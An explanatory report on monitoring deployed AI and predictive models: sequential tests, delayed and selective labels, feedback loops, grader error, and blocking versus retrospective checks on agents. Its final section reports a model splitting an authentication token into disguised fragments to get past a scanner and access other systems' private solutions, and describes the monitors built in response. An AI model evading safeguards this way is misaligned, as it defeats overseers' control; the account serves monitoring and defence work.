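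*KAISEN* (2026) measured the trade-off between false alarms and delay in 48 runs of a CUSUM on clinical risk models for 16 diseases, with a deliberate shift halfway through each run. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but it raised the mean delay from 1.5 to 2.9 monitoring windows and the number of missed shifts from seven to ten. The mean delay covers only the shifts the CUSUM detected, so it understates how much the higher threshold slows detection.

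### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

An ordinary test's 5% false-alarm rate holds only if the operator looks once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If the operator tests a fresh batch every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 days is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Looking repeatedly at one growing sample raises the rate less, because successive looks share most of their data. Ten evenly spaced looks still raise the false-alarm rate of a standard two-sided test from 5% to about 19%, and with unlimited looks a false alarm is certain. The same problem occurs in A/B tests when people check every morning and stop as soon as the difference looks significant.

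Li tested the common industry practice of re-testing the gap between an automated grader's scores and human labels after every new observation. The procedure raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change had happened. Anyone who didn't know when the change occurred would have mistaken those early alarms for fast, correct detections.

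*Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) found that repeatedly checking model accuracy with a naive scheme produced too many false alarms, while schemes based on CUSUM kept the false alarm rate close to their 5% target.

### Tests that allow continuous monitoring

Recent work on deployed models often uses e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. The likelihood ratios behind the CUSUM example are e-values. A score built from them starts at 1, and each failure multiplies it by 1.5 and each success by 0.944. If the failure rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944, which is 1 after rounding.

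The score works like a gambler's money in a fair game, where no betting strategy has an expected profit. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks it. *CELEUS* (2026) gives the general rule of raising the alarm when the score reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Being able to look at any time can require few extra outputs. If failures run at 15% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 250 outputs on average. A single ordinary test for the same rise needs about 220, and the operator has to wait for all of them before looking.

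The comparison is less favourable when the fault starts late. After 1,000 healthy outputs, the logarithm of the score has fallen by about 11, and the operator would need about 900 outputs from the faulty period to recover that loss. Monitors designed for late faults therefore start new scores repeatedly. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025), for example, starts a new sequence of confidence intervals at every time step and uses easily obtained predictions to make up for a shortage of labels. Repeated restarts, like the CUSUM, eventually produce false alarms, at a rate the operator controls.

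The method can also ignore changes that don't concern the operator. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) tests whether a credit model still separates risky loans from safe ones, and takes each month's total number of defaults as given, so a recession that raises defaults everywhere won't necessarily set off its alarm. A margin can also help, because without one, an operator with enough data will eventually get alarms about differences too small to matter. Li tests whether the average score has fallen by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, though mainly to allow for errors in the estimated baseline.

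The statistical guarantees are sound if their assumptions hold, but they limit only false alarms. In Li's partly synthetic tests, the monitor raised no false alarms under any of 16 ways of choosing outputs for the strong grader. But when it sent a fixed 30% of outputs to that grader, it missed a real fall in quality in 28% of runs. Evidence from live systems is scarce for all kinds of monitoring methods. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, of which 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report one in live production.

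### Rare harms

A sample of live outputs, like a test before release, can easily miss a rare harm. If the harm occurs at a rate of r per output, the chance of seeing none in n independent outputs is (1 − r)^n. This chance is 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After n outputs without the harm, the operator can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

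Suppose a chatbot has two million conversations a day, and reviewers check 3,000 of them and find no dangerous medical advice. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 2,000 dangerous conversations a day. To lower that limit to 1 in a million, the operator would have to review three million conversations without finding a case, and the chatbot could still be producing two a day.

The rule assumes that the sample is representative and that reviewers recognise every case. If they miss half of the cases, the limit doubles to about 6/n. The rule also doesn't show whether the rate has changed. To detect a doubling from 1 in 100,000 with the error rates used above, an operator would need to grade nearly a million outputs. Random sampling is therefore too slow to be the main alarm for rare and serious harms. The operator can look for likely cases by searching, for instance, conversations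 about medicines, but the results won't give the rate across all traffic.

### Many slices and many alarms

Tracking slices of traffic separately helps reveal small faults that pooled data would dilute. Li tested a mild fall in quality that affected only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, whether the strong grader scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the outputs, but a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected it at the same grading rates. In the Claude Code case, three changes affected different slices of traffic on different schedules. They were harder to find because together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

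But every slice adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose an operator has 100 server pools, grades 25 outputs a day from each and raises an alarm when six or more fail. A healthy pool sets off the alarm on 3.3% of days, so the operator gets about 100 false alarms a month. If each one takes staff half an hour to dismiss, that adds up to 50 hours a month. If one pool develops a fault each month, only about one alarm in a hundred is the first sign of a fault.

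The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of slices. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% a day across all 100 pools, the operator must grade about 60 outputs from each pool, or 6,000 in total. That is more than twice as many as without the correction, but far fewer than the 217,000 needed to find the 0.8% fault in the overall average.

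*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that the average of several e-values is itself a valid e-value, even if they depend on one another. Averaging e-values across slices instead of applying the Bonferroni correction helps when a fault affects many slices at once. But if only one slice in 100 is faulty, its e-value must reach nearly 2,000 to raise the average to 20, so the operator needs about as much evidence as with the correction.

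Naveed and colleagues describe alert fatigue, in which poorly chosen thresholds produce so many alarms that engineers stop taking them seriously. Fifteen of their sources report problems with thresholds or the quality of alarms. Combining the alarms that a single failure sets off remains an open problem. The number of slices can also grow quickly. Twenty languages, five products and ten software versions make 1,000 combinations, and a combination that yields five graded outputs a day needs 12 days to reach 60. Operators can keep the number down by tracking server pools and recent releases continuously, since technical faults often affect particular pools or releases, and examining finer combinations only after an alarm or a cluster of complaints.

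## How is performance judged when true outcomes arrive late or never?

When outcomes take months or years to arrive, an operator has to judge the system using incomplete results or a substitute for the outcome. In some applications, the system's own decision prevents anyone from learning the outcome.

### How long labels take

Online advertising has some of the shortest waits for true outcomes. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) studied a model at Twitter that predicted whether a user would click on a video advertisement. The click could come a minute, an hour or a day after the advertisement appeared. Campaigns changed so quickly that updating the model even five minutes late could seriously harm its performance. Conversions, which are purchases or other actions the advertiser wants, take longer.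 In a public data set from the advertising company Criteo, about 60% of conversions came within a day of the click, and the slowest took 30 days.

Payment fraud takes days or weeks to confirm. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the time from the first fraud on a card until the card was blocked. Only 1% of the compromised cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day, but a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. When the system misses a fraud, the cardholder sometimes reports it weeks after the payment.

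Lenders commonly treat a loan as defaulted once a payment is 90 days overdue, so a new loan can't count as a default for at least three months, and some loans fail years later. Internal checks add to the delay. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) estimates that six months or more can pass between suspecting a problem and confirming it with real outcomes. In medicine, a radiologist's report can confirm or contradict a scan-reading system within hours, but a prediction that a cancer will return may take years to verify.

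### Early readings and how to correct them

Many databases record a missing outcome as a good one. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a Microsoft database that marked every new purchase as not fraudulent and changed the mark only if a chargeback arrived. A chargeback is a bank's reversal of a payment after the cardholder disputes it.

Counting payments as legitimate until a customer reports fraud makes recent performance look too good. If customers report 60% of frauds within 30 days, a true fraud rate of 1% looks like 0.6% among payments that are a month old. It looks lower still among newer payments, so a graph by payment date will seem to show fraud falling in the latest weeks even when the true rate is steady.

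An operator who knows the distribution of reporting delays can correct for late reports. Let F(a) be the share of frauds that customers report within a days of the payment. The corrected rate is the number of frauds reported so far, divided by the sum of F(a) over all payments. As an invented example, suppose an operator has three batches of 100,000 payments, aged 10, 30 and 90 days, for which F is 0.3, 0.6 and 0.95. Customers have reported 1,850 frauds, which is 0.62% of the 300,000 payments. F(a) sums to 185,000 over the three batches, the equivalent of 185,000 payments with complete labels, and 1,850 divided by 185,000 gives the true rate of 1%.

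Very young batches give noisy estimates. If F is 0.05 after three days, 10,000 payments with a fraud rate of 1% will have produced about five reports, give or take two. The correction multiplies both the count and its error by 20, so the estimated fraud rate could easily be 0.6% or 1.4%.

The correction fails when reporting habits change. Suppose a bank starts sending an alert after each payment, and customers now report 80% of frauds within 30 days. The observed rate among month-old payments rises to 0.8%. An operator who still divides by 0.6 gets 1.33%, so fraud appears to have risen by a third when it has not changed. If reporting instead slows to 45%, a real increase from 1% to 1.33% produces an observed rate of 0.6%, and the operator sees no change. Comparing batches at the same age, such as January's payments after 30 days with February's after 30 days, doesn't require a full delay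 distribution but has the same weakness.

Recent data also make the delays look shorter than they are. Among payments made in the past week, every reported fraud has a delay of less than a week, because the slower reports haven't arrived yet. The operator therefore has to estimate F from older payments or use a method that accounts for the missing reports.

Waiting for complete labels avoids these errors, but the operator then learns how the system performed months ago. Li and colleagues found both choices unsatisfactory because other decision-makers respond to the same incomplete data. When recently reported fraud falls, banks and human reviewers become less cautious and approve more payments, including fraudulent ones. A feedback loop that relies on old readings in this way can overshoot its target.

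### Chapelle's delayed-feedback model

*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) is the standard starting point for handling these delays in advertising. For each click, its model estimates the probability that the user will ever convert and how long a conversion would take. A simpler system would count a user who has not yet bought anything as a failure.

The delay follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, so the average delay is 1/λ. If t days have passed without a conversion, either the user will never convert, which has probability 1 − p, or the conversion will take longer than t days, which has probability p·exp(−λt). The chance that this user will still convert is therefore

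p·exp(−λt) / (1 − p + p·exp(−λt))

If the conversion probability were 10% and the average delay five days, the chance that a click with no conversion so far would still lead to one would be 8.3% after one day, 3.9% after five days and 0.6% after 15. The click therefore counts increasingly as a failure, with no fixed cut-off. Training fits both parts of the model together by finding the parameters that make the observed conversions, delays and missing conversions most probable. After training, the operator keeps the part that predicts conversion and discards the part that predicts delay, as Ktena and colleagues explain.

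Twitter needed to learn from each advertisement immediately, without storing repeated snapshots of the data. Its system added every advertisement to the training data right away as a negative example, then added it again as a positive example if the user clicked. If 20 out of 100 advertisements eventually get a click, the data contains 120 records, 20 of them positive, and a model trained on them predicts a rate of 16.7%. Dividing the positive share (20/120) by the negative share (100/120) recovers the true rate of 20%.

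Ktena and colleagues compared several corrections for such false negatives. Chapelle's method worked best with a simple linear model on a public data set, but all the newer methods they proposed did better than Chapelle's with a deep neural network on Twitter's data. In a live experiment, their approach earned 55% more revenue per thousand requests than training without a correction. This is good evidence of commercial value on one platform, although revenue does not directly measure how accurate the predictions were.

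Delays vary too much for a single exponential curve to describe. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that delays differ between advertisers, often fit no standard family of curves and can change over time. *TWICE* (2026) describes a system that keeps relearning the delays. The system trains the conversion model on a short period after each click and uses later conversions only to update the delay model. This helps the operator keep up with change, but the method still assumes that delays are stable within each group of clicks.

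### Drift tests and confidence-based estimates

When there are too few labels to correct, an operator can check whether the system's inputs or outputs have changed. A common measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The operator divides a quantity such as the model's risk score into bands, and compares each band's current share of cases, a, with its share in a reference period, r:

PSI = Σ (a − r)·ln(a/r)

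Suppose that low, medium and high scores used to make up 50%, 30% and 20% of cases, and now make up 30%, 30% and 40%. The PSI is 0.24, above the 0.2 threshold that financial firms often use. Solozobov points out that this threshold is a rule of thumb without a theoretical basis or known error rates. Another common measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Here it is 0.2, because the share of low scores has fallen by 20 percentage points.

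Drift tests can run within minutes and are good at exposing broken data, such as a field that suddenly arrives empty. But because they measure change, they can also flag the many changes that do no harm.

Confidence-based estimation tries to estimate accuracy itself from the model's confidence in its predictions. A model's confidence is calibrated if predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If a calibrated model makes three predictions with confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, its expected accuracy is their average, about 77%. The operator can calculate this as soon as the model makes the predictions, and can estimate false alarms and missed cases in a similar way. NannyML, an open-source monitoring tool, offers a version of this method.

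The method works only while the confidences remain calibrated, and concept drift can ruin the calibration without changing the inputs. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which of 1,000 discharged patients will return within a month. The model predicts that 800 will stay at home, with 95% confidence in each case, and that 200 will return, with 70% confidence in each case, so its expected accuracy is 90%. The hospital then closes its follow-up clinic, and 20% of the first group return instead of 5%. The patients' ages, diagnoses and histories are the same as before, so the model produces the same scores. Drift tests on the inputs and scores show no change, and the estimated accuracy is still 90%, but the real accuracy has fallen to 78%.

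The PSI can also trigger an alarm when accuracy is improving. If the hospital keeps its clinic but starts to admit healthier patients, the group predicted to stay at home might grow from 80% to 95% of patients. The PSI would be 0.23, high enough for an alarm, while accuracy would rise from 90% to about 94%.

### Solozobov's test of proxy monitoring

Solozobov tested how well such proxies work on a public data set of 590,540 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov divided the 182 days of payments into six 30-day windows, trained a simple fraud model on the first, and used it to score the payments in the other five. Three kinds of monitor tracked the distribution of the model's scores, 52 of its inputs and its uncertainty, without access to the fraud labels.

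The study then altered the data in three ways. One version added increasing amounts of random noise to three inputs. Another combined noise with changes to the labels. The third left the inputs alone and relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate, until the apparent fraud rate fell to 0.2%. The table shows how often the combined monitors reacted. It also gives the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its alerts that are real frauds with the share of frauds it catches.

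| Change to the data | Model's F1 in the last window | Windows in which the monitors reacted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | Not applicable |
| Noise in three inputs | 0.123 | 5 of 5 |
| Noise and changed labels | 0.041 | 5 of 5 |
| Changed labels only | 0.008 | 0 of 5 |

The monitors did not detect the most damaging change. This result follows from the design, because monitors that use only inputs and model scores must give the same readings when neither has changed. It shows a mathematical limit, not how often such drift occurs in practice.

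The perfect detection rates are less impressive than they look. In the first window with added noise, the model's F1 was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without noise, so the monitors reacted to a change that had not measurably harmed performance. The study also counted a detection when the combined score fell more than 0.05 below its value for the same payments without the alteration. A real operator could not apply this test because they would have no unaltered copy of the payments.

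The study has other limitations for operators. It is a single-author preprint based on one data set and artificial drift. Half the weight of the combined score depends on how recent and complete the labels are, so the score falls over time even when the data have not changed. The wider framework includes four proxies that the study did not test: disagreement between models, operational signals such as complaints and staff overrides, estimates from early labels, and approximate labels from other sources. Some of these could detect concept drift because they use information from outside the model. Solozobov's main recommendation, to check real outcomes at regular intervals even when the proxies show no problem, doesn't depend on the weak parts of the evidence.

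### Labels taken from later documents

Some outcomes are written down long before anyone enters them in a database. Radiologists write reports on the scans they examine, and a language model can turn each report into a label. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (2026) used this method to judge commercial software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The language model classified each report as positive, negative or indeterminate. The researchers drew 500 reports at random from 17 facilities. They used 300 to improve the model's instructions and kept 200 for validation, half of them labelled by three senior radiologists.

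Such checks are necessary because even small labelling errors distort the results. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) studies this effect by simulation, and a simple calculation shows how large it can be. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients have a clot. The scan-reading software finds 90% of the clots and flags 5% of healthy patients. The language model misses 5% of the positive reports and labels 2% of the negative ones as positive. It therefore produces 113 positive labels, 18 of them wrong, and the software has flagged about 86 of these patients. The software's measured detection rate is 76%, although its true rate is 90%. If only 20 patients in 1,000 have a clot, the same labelling errors reduce the measured rate to 47%.

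The radiologist's report is also imperfect ground truth. A radiologist may miss the same clot as the software, and one who sees the software's answer before writing the report may adopt it, which makes the two agree more often than they should. Reports written before the radiologist saw the software's result are best for monitoring.

Another substitute is to check the system's output with other models. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes a group of models that monitors software that detects bleeding in the brain and indicates how confident a doctor can be in each result. This check is available while the patient is still waiting, but models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

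Many hospitals have not yet made much progress with these methods. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* reports from interviews that manual comparison of AI results with radiology reports was fairly common, but ten participants did no monitoring, mostly because their projects were at an early stage. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) notes that few accounts of practical experience have been published, even though the Mayo Clinic alone has put 17 of its own algorithms into clinical use in radiology.

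### Outcomes that a decision hides

A lender learns whether the applicants it approved repay their loans, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this problem selective labels. Suppose a lender approves 20,000 of 30,000 applicants, and 5% of those approved default. The approved group was fairly safe, but the lender can't tell whether 80% of the refused applicants would have defaulted or only 8%, so it doesn't know how many of its refusals were unnecessary.

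In fraud detection, too, true outcomes can arrive late or never. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains that investigators have time to check only a few alerts. Other payments get a fraud label only if a customer complains, and some customers rarely read their statements. A payment that the system blocks outright may never get a reliable label.

Selective labels can make a mistake permanent. If a credit model wrongly rates people with short credit histories as bad risks, the lender refuses them and collects no evidence that would correct the model. Retraining on the approved loans won't help, however many there are, because these applicants are missing from the data.

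### Predictions that change their own outcomes

A medical alert is meant to help prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Without that treatment, the model's precision, the share of flagged patients who have the predicted outcome, would be 40%. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent deterioration in 20 of the 40, measured precision drops to 20%, although the model assessed the patients' risk correctly. If the treatment worked perfectly, measured precision would be zero.

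A harmful prediction can appear more accurate than it is. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as unlikely to survive, and 60 of them would die even with full treatment. If doctors withhold treatment from all of them and 90 die, measured precision rises from 60% to 90%. An operator who looked only at precision would prefer this model to one that saved 20 people.

Retraining turns this measurement problem into a fault in the model. Suppose patients with a certain test result have a 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment and a 20% risk with it, and the hospital treats anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%. The first model flags these patients, doctors treat them, and the records show a risk of 20%. A second model trained on those records no longer flags them, so doctors stop the treatment and the risk returns to 40%. A third model, trained on the new records, flags them again. Every other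 version leaves these patients untreated, even though each version fits its training data.

Simulations suggest that acting on a model's predictions can substantially damage models trained afterwards. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, used records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two US health systems to simulate what would happen if doctors acted on predictions and the hospital then retrained its models. With the models set to catch 90% of deaths, a single retraining reduced specificity, the share of survivors correctly left unflagged, by 9% to 39%. Models can also interfere with one another. A mortality model built after the introduction of a kidney-injury model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. These losses depend on assumptions about how often doctors act on a prediction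 and how well the treatment works, so losses in a real hospital could be larger or smaller.

Predictive policing has a similar loop because police record more crime where they patrol. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied a published policing algorithm to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police to areas where they encountered Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey-based estimates suggested the two groups used drugs at roughly equal rates.

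*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) explains how such a gap can grow. In its model, police choose which district to patrol in proportion to past recorded crime, and each patrol adds to the record only for the district it visits. In an invented example, three crimes occur in district A for every two in district B, and each district starts with 100 recorded crimes. By the time A's record reaches 100,000, B's will have reached only about 10,000. Police will then spend 91% of their patrols in A, where 60% of the crime occurs, and that share will keep rising towards 100%. Residents' reports don't depend on where police patrol, so they weaken the loop, but they don't remove it if patrols still add to the record.

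### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known medical case of late and altered outcomes concerns sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems, sold a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis throughout a hospital stay. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers published a large evaluation.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. This measure is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. At the alert threshold studied,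 the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

Treatment alone is unlikely to explain such a low figure, since the model also failed to flag most of the patients who did develop sepsis. The hospital had already turned the alerts off in April 2020, when COVID-19 patients began arriving and set off many false alerts.

In October 2022, the medical news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The results from Michigan therefore describe the original version and don't show how well the one hospitals use now performs.

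A later study of the original model at the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), showed how much the choice of time window matters. The area under the curve was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but it dropped to about the level of chance when the study excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. Orders for tests and drugs appear in a patient's record, so a model's score can rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis, which makes the model seem to have predicted it. An evaluation should therefore count only predictions that come early enough to give the doctor new information.

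### Remedies and their ethical limits

The most direct way to recover hidden outcomes is to make a few random exceptions. The lender in the earlier example could approve 2% of its 10,000 refused applicants, chosen by lottery. If 60 of these 200 people default, the default rate among refused applicants is about 30%, with a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. Each person approved this way represents 50 refused applicants, so the lender can weight each one by 50 when it retrains the model. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting, because the weight is one divided by the probability of being chosen. Operators of fraud filters can do the same by letting through a small random share of the payments they would normally block.

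These exceptions put people at risk. The 60 borrowers who default may end up with debts and a damaged credit record, so the lender should keep the loans small and exclude anyone who plainly can't afford one. Randomly denying patients a treatment that is known to work would be unacceptable, but a hospital can justify a randomised trial if doctors are unsure whether the alert helps, an ethics committee approves, and staff remain free to treat any patient they are worried about.

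Before launch, a hospital can run the model silently, recording its predictions without showing them to doctors. The model then can't influence the outcomes, so they provide a clean baseline. The ethical problem is that staff may learn that a patient is in danger and do nothing. The hospital therefore needs to decide in advance when staff must step in, and should end the silent period once it has enough evidence.

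Expert review of a random sample suits cases where the evidence is available and only the judgement is missing. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers software that clears normal X-rays without a radiologist. The usual audits compare radiologists' reports, so they can't be done when no radiologist writes one. The article proposes that radiologists report on a random sample of the X-rays the software has cleared. They shouldn't know the software's answer, because it could influence theirs. The sample must include cleared X-rays as well as flagged ones, because reviewing only flagged cases can't reveal disease the software missed.

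This kind of expert review takes specialists' time that other patients may need and gives more people access to private records. The hospital must also act quickly on what the reviewers find. If an audit reveals that a patient has cancer, the hospital should phone the patient rather than wait for the quarterly report. In lending, however, expert review cannot show whether a person who was refused a loan would have repaid it.

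Causal adjustment uses existing records to estimate what would have happened without the system's intervention. Suppose a model flags 200 patients, 100 frail and 100 robust, and doctors treat 80 of the frail patients and 20 of the robust ones. Among the untreated, 12 of the 20 frail patients and 16 of the 80 robust ones deteriorate. That is an overall rate of 28%, which is too low an estimate for all 200 patients because most of the untreated were robust. The analyst therefore gives each untreated frail patient a weight of 5 and each untreated robust patient a weight of 1.25, so that each group again represents 100 people. The estimated rate for all 200 without treatment is then 40%.

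The estimate is right only if frailty accounts for all the relevant differences between treated and untreated patients. If doctors also favored patients who looked sicker in ways the records don't capture, the untreated patients were healthier than their frailty group as a whole, and 40% is too low. The method also needs some untreated patients in every frailty group. If doctors treat every frail patient, the records can't show what would happen to frail patients without treatment, and it would be wrong to withhold care to find out. Comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold requires weaker assumptions and changes nobody's care, but it shows the effect only for patients near the threshold. Withdrawing a treatment on the basis of such estimates could harm patients if an assumption is wrong, so a hospital should have independent evidence first.

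## How are live conversations and agent actions checked?

An operator who never learns how an answer turned out can still examine the answer itself. Checks on live traffic cover what a chatbot tells people and what an agent does, such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email. They can catch fluent but wrong answers that count as successes in the server's failure rates. No operator can employ enough people to read all the traffic of a large service, so automated graders do most of the checking, and their mistakes distort the results.

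### From log to action

Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a day, and its operator wants to know how often it gives dangerous medical advice. (The numbers in this example, which continues below, are invented.) The work has six steps:

1. Log. The operator stores each conversation with its time, the versions of the model and its instructions, and any documents or tools the chatbot used.
2. Sample. The operator chooses which conversations to examine, or examines all of them if grading is cheap enough.
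3. Grade. An automated grader compares each conversation with a written standard, such as "recommends more than the maximum dose", and flags those that break it.
4. Cluster. Software groups similar flagged conversations, so that 300 flags about one painkiller reach the staff as a single problem.
5. Review. People read some conversations from each group and decide whether the flags are right and how serious the problem is.
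6. Act. The operator blocks or corrects the behaviour and adds the confirmed cases to the tests for the next version.

A random sample catches few rare faults, so operators may also search for likely cases. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating.

OpenAI also builds tests from production traffic. The Production Benchmarks in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consist of difficult conversations that existing models did not handle well, so error rates on them do not represent ordinary use. A separate technique, Deployment Simulation, uses real traffic to estimate before release how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI used it to track 20 categories of unwanted behaviour, including lying about tools and producing disallowed sexual content. Old conversations can't show how people will use abilities that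 only the new model has, so live checks are still necessary after release.

### How grader errors distort a measured rate

A grader can miss dangerous advice and can flag harmless advice. Its sensitivity is the share of dangerous conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves unflagged. If p is the true share of dangerous conversations, then

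flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false ones. Solving for p gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader flags 1.0% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%, the true rate is 0.005/0.795, or 0.63%. One day's traffic then looks like this:

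| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 503 | 126 | 629 |
| Harmless | 497 | 98,874 | 99,371 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The grader is right about 99.5% of harmless conversations, but half its flags are false because there are 158 harmless conversations for every dangerous one.

Suppose an update to the grader reduces its specificity to 99.3%. The flagged share rises to 1.2% even though the chatbot's behaviour hasn't changed. An operator who still puts 99.5% into the formula will estimate the true rate at 0.88%, an apparent increase of 40%. Keeping the same version of the grader avoids such jumps. If a change is unavoidable, the operator can run both versions on the same stored conversations and measure the difference.

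The correction also depends on how well the operator knows the grader's error rates, which must be estimated from conversations that people have also judged. If the grader flagged five of 1,000 conversations that reviewers consider harmless, its estimated specificity is 99.5%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 98.8% to 99.8%, which puts the rate of dangerous advice between zero and about 1%. With 100 false flags among 20,000 harmless conversations, the range for that rate narrows to between 0.5% and 0.75%, if the sensitivity really is 80%.

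Sensitivity is harder to measure because only about one in 800 unflagged conversations is a missed case. Operators can plant artificial cases and count how many the grader catches, but real cases may be less obvious.

Reviewers can avoid both estimates by reading random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations. Suppose they confirm that 100 of 200 flagged conversations are dangerous and find four dangerous ones among 3,000 unflagged. This puts the true rate at 1% × 0.5 plus 99% × 0.13%, or about 0.63% again. The plausible range is still about 0.5% to 0.9% because they found only four missed cases. But the human labels come from the same period as the flags, so a change in the grader can't bias the result, although reviewers' mistakes still can. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring among the field's open questions.

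### Blocking, near-live and retrospective checks

An operator can check an output before anyone receives it, shortly afterwards, or long afterwards. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

| Check | Delay | Main cost | Harm it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking: holds each output or action until it passes | None, but the user waits for a fraction of a second or longer | Slower service and false stops | Any harm that the check recognises |
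| Near-live: runs just behind the system | Seconds to minutes, plus the time staff take to respond | Computing, and staff on call | Later steps in the same session, and repeats elsewhere |
| Retrospective: searches stored logs | Hours to months | Storage, computing and loss of privacy | Future cases; the operator can also compensate people already affected |

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, offers a blocking check called auto-review. According to an August 2026 technical report from OpenAI, a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before Codex executes them, and either blocks risky calls or asks the user to confirm them.

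Limiting a blocking check to actions that need special permission reduces delays and false stops. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to finish a task, and the check takes half a second and wrongly stops 0.5% of harmless actions. Checking every action adds 100 seconds, and the chance of at least one false stop is 63% (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Checking only the ten actions that need special permission adds five seconds and reduces that chance to about 5%, but the check then misses any harm done through ordinary actions.

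A near-live check doesn't make anyone wait, but it can't take back an answer that someone has already read. An agent that acts every two seconds will take 150 more actions during a five-minute delay. This may be tolerable if the operator can restore the agent's files from a backup, but not if the agent is making payments. People add further delay. OpenAI's monitors for research runs and internal coding agents are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, which is enough time for 900 actions at the same pace. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour.

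Retrospective searches are useful when the operator learns only later what to look for. Short conversations are cheap to grade at Li's price per call, but long agent transcripts cost far more. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an attack by OpenAI's test agents. Three investigators analysed about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, using roughly $400,000 in free model credits, some of it on experiments. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

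### Why the whole sequence matters

Naveed and colleagues point out that checking only an agent's final response can miss endless loops, unnecessary tool calls, half-finished tasks and unsafe actions that led to a correct answer. Checking each action separately can also miss problems, because steps that look harmless on their own can add up to something the user would never have approved.

In 2026, OpenAI found a model working around a scanner while staff were trying it out. The model was designed to work alone for long periods, and it was trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. The scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner had no complete token to detect.

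After several such incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that checks the entire sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a user's instructions or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test that replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. The post gives no detection rates. Because the test replayed known failures, it is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

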